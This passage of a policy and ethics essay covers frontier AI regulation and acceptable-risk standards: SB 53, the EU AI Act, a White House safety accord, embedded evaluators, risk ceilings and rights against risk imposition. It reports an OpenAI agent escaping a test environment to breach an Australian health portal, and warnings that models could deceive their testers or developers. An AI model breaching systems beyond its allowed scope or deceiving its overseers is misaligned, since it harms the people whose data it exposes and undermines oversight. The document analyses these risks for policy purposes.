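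The penalties may even discourage ambitious promises, because California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework but not for leaving a precaution out of it. If the developer in the release case promised the $200 million precaution that would halve the risk and then skipped it, the maximum fine would be 0.5% of the money it saved. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. That would still have been only 5% of the savings. A developer can also change its rules and has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so in principle it could loosen a limit, release a model and explain afterwards.

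Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as creating a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate. That goes further than the text, which lets the attorney general sue a company for violating its safety framework but not for having a poor one. The framework could still matter in an ordinary negligence case, because SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place. A victim could point out that the company skipped a precaution it had described as necessary.

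The public will also see little of what companies report. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymous, combined information, starting in 2027. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that a company need not tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a specific and substantial danger. The law protects employees from retaliation for reporting such a danger to the attorney general, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and it does not protect outside evaluators.

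### The European Union's reporting duty

George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center finds that the three state laws are bringing American regulation closer to the European Union's AI Act. The European law is stricter in some respects. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks as well as describe how they handle them, and the European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with $20 billion in yearly sales, the maximum fine would be $600 million, three times the cost of the precaution in the release case.

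Article 55 of the Act requires these developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A voluntary code of practice, which Meta refused to sign, sets specific deadlines for reporting incidents without "undue delay". Signatories promise a first report within two days if an incident disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and fifteen days for most other serious harm.

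Lawyers disagree about whether the duty covers unreleased models. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which suggests that an accident in a developer's own laboratory falls outside the Act. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission's guidelines apply the duties for the most powerful models from the start of the main training run onward. The hardest case is a laboratory test that reaches the real world by mistake. The developer can argue that it was only testing, and the owner of the system that the model broke into can argue that the test took place on a live computer.

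### The breach of an Australian health portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes OpenAI's case as a testing incident in which a model reached beyond its test environment, and reports similar disclosures from Anthropic and Meta.

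California's law would probably not have required OpenAI to report the breach even if the portal had been in California. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around the developer's controls can count even if no one is hurt, but only if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Legislators narrowed the definition when they amended the bill, limiting some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. New York's law uses the same definition, so its shorter reporting deadline would have made no difference.

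The European duty might have covered a similar breach of a French or German portal if it exposed patients' records in violation of data protection law, but OpenAI could have argued that the Act exempts testing.

A duty to report only incidents that injure people misses much of the useful evidence. An AI agent that enters a health database and does little damage shows what a more capable one might do. Aviation regulators have long collected reports of near misses. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Weil's proposal to award punitive damages for near misses would also depend on people finding out about them, but it would give developers a strong reason not to disclose them.

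Even a wide definition and a short deadline don't help if the developer fails to notice the incident. A company that monitors its agents badly may discover a breach months late, and under California's law it would still have 15 days from then to report it.

### The White House accord

Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind. The two-page document describes four layers of control, according to Mascellino:

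1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It also makes sure that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that someone fixes the problems they find.

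The accord is more specific than the state laws are about how a company should organise its safety work, but like them, it lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable. It contained no dates until 3 December, when the companies and Trump's AI task force agreed on a timetable. Each company has until 31 December to form its internal team, hire an auditor and publish a roadmap for technical controls, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The timetable sets no date for finishing the first audit.

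The accord sets no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The task force's leaders were firmer in October, when they warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", according to *Trump's AI task force starts work* (Stan, 2026). They also began planning a system through which companies would report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Such a system could cover cases that the state laws miss, such as the Medicare breach. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, so a company that stayed silent would mainly risk annoying officials. That may matter to a company that expects to need their informal approval for its next model.

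Both the accord and the Illinois law let the developer hire its own auditor. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows why this is a problem. Industrial plants there had to hire their own auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, randomly chose about half of 473 plants, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had others recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

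Measuring smoke is much easier than judging whether a model is safe, so rechecking an AI auditor's work would be harder. But a government could cheaply copy the other two changes by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from a levy on developers.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than any of these laws requires by letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

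A month later, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The four organisations each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These evaluators can see much that a published framework leaves out, such as whether staff follow the company's rules when a release is late. Anthropic likens METR's staff to resident bank examiners, but those examiners work for the government and the bank cannot send them away, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to accept a redaction or delay it might otherwise dispute, even if the company never threatens it.

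Delays matter because if a report on a dangerous flaw comes out two months late, millions of people may already have used the model. Redactions are easier to police than delays. SB 53 requires a company to describe and justify any redactions in the safety documents it has to publish, and to keep the full text for five years. If a similar rule applied to evaluators' reports, readers would at least know what kind of information was missing.

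### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company would use the time to work on security and on alignment, which means making the model pursue the goals its developers intend. No law required the delay, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable.

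Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7% of the six weeks (*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, December 2026). A small effect is plausible, because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and its competitors have made no matching promise.

The estimate measures only how much time the world gains, but the developer can also learn something useful during a delay. In the earlier example of an uncertain release, a year's delay was worthwhile if it had more than an 18% chance of revealing whether the technology was safe. If the loss from a delay is proportional to its length, a six-week delay needs a chance of just over 2%. Six weeks of security work could easily meet that threshold, even if it barely slows the field.

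Anthropic decided on the six-week delay faster than any legislature could have imposed one, and against its own immediate commercial interest. But outsiders can't tell whether six weeks is enough, and they have no power to extend the delay if it isn't. An agreement among all the leading developers to wait might break antitrust law.

### Who should set the limit

Supporters of letting companies write their own safety rules argue mainly that companies understand the technology and that it changes quickly. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warns that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but leave people unprotected if they wait. It proposes letting companies design their own precautions, since they have much of the expertise, while governments check the companies' claims and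 collect evidence for better laws later. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) first outlined this approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

The timetable supports the argument that legislation is slower to change than developers' own rules. New York's legislature passed its law in 2025, but the law takes effect in 2027, and the Illinois audits begin in 2028. A developer may release several generations of models in that time and can rewrite its own rules for each one.

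However, a developer can rewrite its rules to suit itself. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* said the company might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to check first that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Still, if every developer had a clause like this, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them.

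The chemical industry's experience is discouraging too. After the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, where gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people, the main American trade association launched a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that the programme's members improved their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies. At the time, the programme had neither outside audits nor effective punishment for members who ignored it. The inspection institute that American nuclear operators set up after Three Mile Island has a better reputation, but it has the backing of a government regulator that can close a plant.

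AI companies may be moving towards something similar. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under a government agency's supervision. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before release. The stockbrokers' authority can fine or expel its members, and brokers generally must belong to it to deal with the public. An AI body without comparable powers would be more like Responsible Care.

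The argument from knowledge is a good reason to let a developer choose its methods, since it usually knows better than an official which filter or test will reduce a risk. But its engineers have no special knowledge of how much risk strangers ought to bear. The developer in the release case could reasonably decide how to reduce the chance of an accident from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, while someone else decided whether 1 in 100,000 was low enough.

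## Safety as a justification, and how much risk is acceptable

Someone who has to decide whether a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster is low enough needs a standard for acceptable risk. Most people who want to restrict developers appeal to safety, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People should prevent serious harm to others when the cost of doing so is proportionate.
2. Developers left alone accept too much risk.
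3. The norm in question reduces that risk at a proportionate cost.
4. The norm is therefore justified.

Supporters have to make this argument separately for each norm, because it may justify a week-long audit but not a ban.

Few people reject the first premise, but people disagree about which costs are proportionate. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, describes the main approaches in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). Some regulators require a precaution if its total benefits exceed its total costs. Others set a maximum risk that nobody may impose on any individual, whatever the benefits. Regulators can also demand state-of-the-art precautions everywhere, but HSE points out that furniture factories would then have to be as clean as medicine factories.

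### Comparing totals

The Hand formula and the UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* both compare totals. The guidance recommends cost-benefit analysis because resources are limited. A government that spends $200 million to prevent 50 expected deaths has made a mistake if the same money would have prevented 100 deaths on the roads.

The result depends heavily on the value placed on a life. In 2001 HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million, though it thought higher values appropriate for risks that people particularly dread. At £1 million a life, halving the risk in the release case is worth £50 million, which is too little to justify a $200 million precaution. At the American figure of $10 million a life, the same precaution is easily justified.

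Comparing totals also rules out extra caution about large disasters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a choice between a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies and a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected deaths are 0.001 and 0.0005, so anyone who minimises them must risk the larger accident. Under this method, no risk is too high if the benefits are large enough. HSE disagrees, because it believes society finds some risks unacceptable whatever their benefits.

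### The British and American ceilings

A ceiling on risk has its own drawbacks. HSE warns that regulators may base decisions on worst cases that bear little resemblance to reality, at great expense. A ceiling also gives developers no reason to reduce risks that are already below it.

HSE therefore combines the two standards. Above an upper limit, it treats a risk as unacceptable except in unusual circumstances. Below a lower limit, it usually requires no further action. Between the limits, a risk is tolerable only if the company has made it as low as reasonably practicable. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* sets out the same condition. The company may leave out a further precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

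The upper limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have no choice about the risk. The lower limit is 1 in a million for both. For a major industrial site, HSE also says the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people should not exceed 1 in 5,000 a year.

The American Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bases its safety goals for reactors on the risks people already face. A reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to the average neighbour's risk of sudden death from other accidents, and the plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to neighbours' risk of dying from cancer. When the NRC adopted the goals in 1986, Americans' yearly chance of accidental death was about 5 in 10,000, so the first goal permits a yearly chance of about 1 in 2 million. The cancer goal permits about 1 in 500,000. The goals are non-binding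 policy, but the NRC says they have influenced its later decisions.

The table applies these ceilings to the release case, assuming the developer makes one release that year. Each person's risk in this case is 1 in 10,000 if the victims would all live in one city and 1 in 80 million if they could be anyone.

| Ceiling | Yearly limit | Victims in one city | Victims anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, highest tolerable risk to a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Exactly at the limit | 8,000 times below |
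| HSE, broadly acceptable risk | 1 in 1 million | 100 times above | 80 times below |
| NRC, sudden death | 1 in 2 million | 200 times above | 40 times below |
| HSE, large accidents, extended to a million deaths | 1 in 100 million | 10,000 times above | 10,000 times above |

The last row extends HSE's limit because, read literally, the limit would permit the release, since 1 in 10,000 is half of 1 in 5,000. But HSE wrote the limit for accidents at the scale of a chemical works, and it would be odd to tolerate a million deaths as often as fifty. A simple extension lowers the permitted frequency by the same factor as the deaths increase. A million is 20,000 times fifty, so the limit falls from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100 million.

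Limits on individual risk barely constrain a developer that slightly endangers everyone. If all 8 billion people faced a 1 in a million annual chance of death, which is considered broadly acceptable, the expected deaths would be 8,000 a year. A worldwide release with that level of risk would meet every limit on individual risk and fail only the test for large accidents.

For the city, the risk from the release is at the limit of what HSE would tolerate, and the developer would still have to make it as low as reasonably practicable. HSE sets no fixed ratio of cost to expected harm prevented for gross disproportion. If it set the ratio at three to one, the developer would have to buy the third $200 million precaution, which prevents $125 million of expected harm. Under the Hand formula, the developer could skip it. With that precaution, the chance of the accident would be 1 in 80,000.

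HSE based its figures on the risks people have put up with, not on a theory of how much risk is fair. It took its limit on large accidents from the oil and chemical installations on Canvey Island in the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE says this limit may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam. It also calls its limits guidelines that "rarely bite", since most British industries are far safer than the limits require. In the late 1990s, for example, the public's yearly chance of being killed by domestic gas was about 1 in 1.5 million.

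The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is reconsidering whether companies must keep reducing risks that are already below the legal limit. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, reports that the NRC considered and rejected a pure "go/no-go" system of radiation limits. The NRC kept its existing limits and its assumption that harm rises in proportion to dose. But it proposes to replace the duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable with a "graded approach". According to the American Institute of Physics, the NRC would no longer expect operators to keep minimising workers' doses below the limit of 5 rem a year. The Union of Concerned Scientists sees no technical or practical basis for the change. If harm is proportional to dose, as the NRC still assumes, a worker who receives 4 rem would be safer receiving 2.

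### Aaronson's 2%

American aviation regulators accept no more than a one in a billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a safe landing, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out. AI has no comparable limit, and developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. A company might promise stronger safeguards once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, without stating what probability of an attack it would accept. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that most thresholds for intolerable risk are qualitative or describe capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework a score of 7% for setting a risk tolerance, and recommends that companies state the largest probability and severity of harm they will accept.

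Some developers consider only how much risk a release would add to a baseline, such as the models already on sale, and they choose different baselines. This approach can let the total risk rise gradually. If each of ten successive models is 10% more dangerous than the last, every developer can truthfully call its addition small, but the tenth model is about 2.6 times as dangerous as the model that preceded the first.

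In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he might accept a probability of existential catastrophe as high as 2% in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He calls this probability his "Faust parameter". Häggström applies the idea to extinction from AI, and also reports Aaronson's argument that AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström won't give his own figure, but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

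Aaronson's Faust parameter is different from his estimate of the actual danger, though readers often confuse the two. He put the chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%, and the chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity at least as high. In *On being wrong about AI*, he explains with some irony that he got the 2% by taking the geometric mean of 50%, which his most worried friends might consider sane, and 0.1%, which his other friends might. The mean is indeed 2.2%, but a regulator could hardly license a model based on an estimate made this way.

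### How small risks add up

Häggström's main objection to a Faust parameter is that people might apply it to each release. If OpenAI may take a 2% chance of destroying the world with GPT-5, it can presumably do so again with GPT-6, and its competitors can do the same. If each of *n* independent releases has a probability *p* of disaster, the probability of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

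If each release carries a 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases is 0.98³⁵, or 49%. In the release case, the probability *p* of an accident that kills a million people is 1 in 10,000, so a thousand such releases would carry a 9.5% chance of at least one such accident.

The risk allowed for each release therefore has to be far lower than the total risk that people would accept. A total risk of 2% across 35 releases allows each a risk of about 1 in 1,700, and a total of 1 in 10,000 across a thousand releases allows each a risk of 1 in 10 million.

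The formula assumes that the releases are independent, which may be wrong. Suppose there is a 2% chance that all models of a certain design are lethal, and a 98% chance that none is. The first release would then show which is true, and the other 34 would add no further risk. Real releases probably fall between these two cases, since models share methods and flaws but each new one can do things the last could not. A long safe record is therefore reassuring about similar models, but much less so about a far more capable one.

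Someone also has to add up the risks from separate sources. HSE assesses all the chemical units a company runs at one site as a single activity, so the company can't meet the limit by dividing its plant into small parts. An AI regulator could similarly set a yearly risk limit for each developer, but ten developers at that limit would together impose ten times as much risk as one.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous harms

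If GPT-5 had a 1 in a million chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000. Häggström gives this figure great weight but does not treat it as decisive, because decision theorists disagree about whether to multiply very small probabilities by very large harms.

The difficulty is that the harm can grow without limit. Counting the 10¹⁶ people who might live on Earth in future raises the expected deaths from 8,000 to 10 billion. On some of Bostrom's estimates, which include people living in other galaxies or as computer simulations, even a chance of 10⁻³⁰ would mean trillions of expected deaths. Häggström thinks crossing a street is more likely than that to start a global catastrophe, as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to do in 1914. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes a similar problem in ordinary safety engineering, where even a negligible chance of existential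 catastrophe can make the severity appear infinite.

Ignoring small probabilities doesn't solve the problem. If a regulator disregards every risk below 1 in a million, a developer could get one large risk disregarded by splitting it into a thousand small ones. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), prove that every theory has some unwelcome result. It must let tiny chances of vast gains outweigh any certain good, refuse enormous gains to avoid tiny increases in risk, or allow A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

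The dispute matters less for the release case. A chance of 1 in 10,000 is about that of tossing thirteen heads in a row, and people insure their houses against dangers that are roughly that likely. Häggström also sees no need to count people a million years from now, since AI may threaten people already alive.

### The Trinity test

In 1945, Manhattan Project scientists faced a tiny probability of an enormous harm. Edward Teller had suggested in 1942 that an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough heat to spread the reaction around the world. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller calculated that hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than the reactions could supply it, so the reactions would die out. In their surviving report, which dates from 1946, a year after the Trinity test, they still noted that the argument was complex and that satisfactory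 experiments were lacking.

Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago, later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. With 2.3 billion people alive, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equaled about 6,900 expected deaths. Hans Bethe, who had checked Teller's idea, denied that there had been any such probability and said the calculations ruled out ignition.

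Bethe was right about the physics, but a calculation can be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (2010), by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, shows that when the calculated risk is tiny, most of the overall risk can come from the chance of a mistake in the calculation. Suppose physicists calculate a 1 in a billion chance of disaster, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have made a serious mistake, and the chance of disaster if they have is 1 in 100. The overall chance is then about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the calculated figure. In 1954 American weapons designers wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would play little part in the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb. The bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force and spread fallout over inhabited islands.

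Häggström sees a similarity between the Konopinski report and OpenAI's account of GPT-4. The company concluded in 2023 that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and released it even though it said that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". The physicists had better evidence, because they knew which reaction would have to spread and could compare the energy it would gain and lose. OpenAI relied on tests, which can't cover every situation a model will meet, and Häggström warns that a sufficiently capable model could deceive its testers.

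### Whether developers accept too much risk

The argument's second premise can hold even if developers aren't unusually greedy. A release is worthwhile for society if its benefits exceed its expected harm. But a developer compares its own shares of the two, so it takes too much risk whenever its share of the benefits is larger than its share of the harm.

In the release case, a developer with $50 billion in assets would bear only 0.5% of the expected harm. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators keep about 2% of the value of their innovations. A developer that kept 2% of the benefits and paid for 0.5% of the harm would be willing to release a technology whose expected harm was up to four times its benefits.

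This reasoning is weaker for the largest catastrophes, because executives don't want to die either. However, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent can be reasonable for humanity to accept, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. A founder whose company succeeds stands to gain more wealth and fame than anyone else, but would lose only their own life in a catastrophe.

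Ideology may also make some developers take more risk. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary, quotes the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior. This is only one researcher's estimate, and the commentary relies heavily on personal ties between people at AI companies as evidence. The premise has enough support without the commentary, at least for accidents that a developer could never pay for.

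### Delay also costs lives

A norm that makes a release safer can still lead to more deaths than it prevents. Suppose the technology in the release case would save ten lives a day. A precaution that halves the risk prevents 50 expected deaths, so it is worthwhile only if it delays the release by less than five days.

Bostrom applies this reasoning to superintelligence. He compares developing it to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. Refusing surgery isn't safe, because the disease will kill the patient anyway. He adds that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from developing superintelligence quickly, because they have less time to wait or less to lose. Governments that give priority to the worst off therefore have a reason to hurry, he argues.

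His 97% limit on acceptable risk depends on valuing a year of life centuries from now as much as next year. Several of his other models discount future years by 3% annually. If people die at a constant yearly rate *m* and discount the future at a rate *r*, their remaining life is worth 1/(*m* + *r*) years. With *r* at 3%, that is about 18 years without superintelligence (*m* = 1/40) and 33 years with it (*m* = 1/1,400). The highest acceptable risk then falls to 44%, which is still very high.

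Häggström objects that most people would not take the gamble. He doubts that they would accept even a 1% chance of AI killing them in 2030 in return for a chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey, but Bostrom himself observes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die at once. A company that launches superintelligence also makes the decision for everyone, unlike the patient in Bostrom's comparison, who decides only about his own operation.

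Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy, and in introducing the paper he stresses that it leaves out other important factors. The analysis applies mainly to long pauses across the whole field. Most norms proposed for developers would delay individual releases by weeks, which would delay cures only if the cures were waiting on those releases. Forecasters expected Anthropic's six-week delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. If the same is true of useful capabilities, the delay causes far fewer deaths than a six-week delay in cures would. The argument against delay is much stronger for a finished drug, or an AI system that already saves lives in hospitals.

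### Careless rivals

Developers often argue that if a careful company stops, careless ones will take its place. Bostrom lists this as one way a pause could backfire, since the work might move underground or to less cooperative countries. He also worries that governments would exempt military projects, and that better chips and algorithms would accumulate during the pause and cause a more dangerous leap when it ended.

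Suppose a careful developer's release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing disaster and a careless competitor's has a 10 in 10,000 chance. If only the competitor releases, the risk is 10 in 10,000. If both release, it is about 11 in 10,000. The careful developer's release therefore makes the world safer only if it makes the competitor less likely to release. If the competitor would otherwise certainly go ahead, that probability has to fall by more than 10 percentage points to offset the risk the careful developer adds. If the careful developer is only twice as safe as the competitor, the probability has to fall by more than 50 points.

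A careful developer might achieve that by taking the competitor's customers or by showing governments which safeguards are practical. But it might also have the opposite effect. Aaronson, who was working on safety at OpenAI at the time, recalls friends asking whether the company had endangered the world by drawing Google into a race. Each developer also judges for itself whether it is more careful than its competitors.

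The Manhattan Project began largely because its scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. Joseph Rotblat left the project for that reason, but almost all his colleagues stayed, because the war with Japan and their own curiosity had given them other reasons to finish.

The argument is strongest against a developer stopping alone. A law that binds every developer in a country removes the advantage for domestic rivals, though foreign companies may still benefit. Governments can reduce that foreign advantage by applying the same rules to every model sold in their territory, as the European Union does, but those rules don't cover a foreign laboratory that keeps its model for its own use. To address that case, a national norm may have to protect a careful developer's lead, for instance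 by requiring better security against theft instead of a long pause.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* describes how safety methods can backfire in a similar way. If a reckless company would launch a system at a 10% risk of catastrophe but not at 20%, it will launch once a technique cuts the risk from 20% to 10%. The world's risk from that company then rises from zero to 10%. A rule against launching at 10% would prevent this, so better techniques may need to be paired with a limit on acceptable risk.

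### What a total leaves out

Even if all three premises are true, the safety argument may leave out part of what is wrong with a release. The expected deaths in the release case are 100 whether the developer asked the people at risk, ignored them or deceived them. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry suggests judging both the size of a risk and the act of imposing it, including who causes it and who benefits.

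British regulators sometimes impose stricter controls than the level of risk alone would justify. After four teenagers died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began to license adventure centres for young people, although the Health and Safety Executive acknowledged that the risk of death had been low. The public expected a very high standard of care from anyone who took charge of other people's children.

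*Suicidal Compassion* objects to letting a small group gamble with everyone's future, however good its members think the odds are. A ceiling on risk only partly answers that objection, because someone still has to set it. A resident of the city could accept the estimate of 100 expected deaths, agree that the benefits are greater, and still say that the developer had no right to risk her life.

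## Rights against being put at risk, and compensation

A resident who says a developer may not risk her life is claiming a right, not just asking for the risk to be counted among the technology's harms. Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition*, describes a man who plays Russian roulette on someone asleep. The chamber turns out to be empty, and the sleeper never finds out. But no amount of pleasure for the man could justify the act, and a bystander could rightly have used force to stop him. Smith treats these as signs that the man infringed the sleeper's rights.

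In the release case, too, probably nobody will be hurt, so if people have rights only against actual harm, the developer will almost certainly infringe no one's rights.

### Whether a harmless risk wrongs anyone

In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe imagines a drunk driver, Beth, who narrowly misses a pedestrian, Adam, who never notices her. Whether Beth wronged Adam and whether the risk itself harmed him are separate questions, and someone could answer no to both. On that view, Beth broke a sensible law and showed bad character, but Adam has no complaint, because a wrongful risk is only a wrongful harm that might have happened.

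The legal philosopher John Oberdiek thinks Adam does have a complaint. In *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012), he asks why imposing a risk needs justification at all, whereas lawyers usually ask when a risk is unjustified. He argues that imposing a risk reduces people's autonomy. Someone who hides traps in a field takes safe paths away from a walker, even if she misses every trap. Imposing a risk similarly leaves people with fewer safe options, which harms their interest in running their own lives even if they are never hurt or upset. Oberdiek claims only that imposing a risk needs a good reason, and he accepts that there often is one.

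In a review of the article for Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss one another's work, the law professor Anthony Sebok asked what loss of autonomy remains once the danger has passed. If someone secretly fires a gun at a woman eating dinner and the chamber is empty, she has the same options afterwards as before. A second commentator compared a gun that will kill a man only if he stays in his chair with a device that will kill him only if he moves. The device closes off every option except staying, but if he intends to stay, the gun is clearly the worse threat.

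Stephen Perry, another legal philosopher, gave a more basic reason to doubt that risk is a harm, and *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) explains it. Suppose that a quarter of the men who breathe a certain dose of a toxin at work develop severe lung disease. Each man either has the bodily traits that make the toxin dangerous to him or lacks them. The 25% describes the group, and people apply it to individuals only because they don't know who has the traits. The toxin made no difference to a man who lacks them. In the release case, too, it may already be settled whether the technology will cause the accident, even though nobody can tell.

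The House of Lords reasoned in a similar way in *Hotson v East Berkshire* (1987). A 13-year-old boy injured his hip falling from a tree, and the hospital missed the injury for five days. The trial judge found a 75% chance that he would have become disabled anyway, and awarded him a quarter of full damages for the lost chance. The Lords overturned the award because, on the balance of probabilities, the fall had already made the disability inevitable, so in their view the delay had caused him no loss. Sebok notes that a slowly growing number of jurisdictions now compensate patients for a lost chance.

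In *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, Bowen (2022) also argues that risk is rarely, if ever, harmful. He uses the common definition on which an event harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. A woman who learns that her housemate played Russian roulette on her might lose sleep, buy a lock or move out. Those are harms, but they happen after the risk was imposed and might not happen at all.

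Neither Perry nor Bowen concludes that imposing a risk is innocent. Perry thinks people have an interest in the security of their lives as well as in staying alive, and that rights can protect both. Bowen assumes from the start that the roulette matters morally. So Oberdiek can be right that a risk needs justification even if his explanation fails. A simpler explanation is that rights have to guide people before they act. If the sleeper had a right only against actual harm, the man couldn't use it to decide whether to pull the trigger, because he doesn't know which chamber holds the bullet.

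### The problem of paralysis

If everyone has a right against risk, however, it seems to forbid far too much. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis:

1. Everyone has a right that others not put them at risk of harm without their consent.
2. It is always wrong to infringe a right.
3. Driving, cooking and almost everything else people do puts someone at some risk.
4. Almost everything people do is therefore wrong, unless everyone at risk consents.

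Smith gives the example of making toast, which carries a tiny chance, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. Nobody thinks the neighbour has a right that others not make toast, so anyone who believes in a right against risk has to reject one of the premises. They can change the first premise by limiting the right to high risks. Or they can reject the second and accept that people may sometimes infringe the right, perhaps if they pay compensation or if the risk is part of a fair exchange.

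### Why a probability threshold fails

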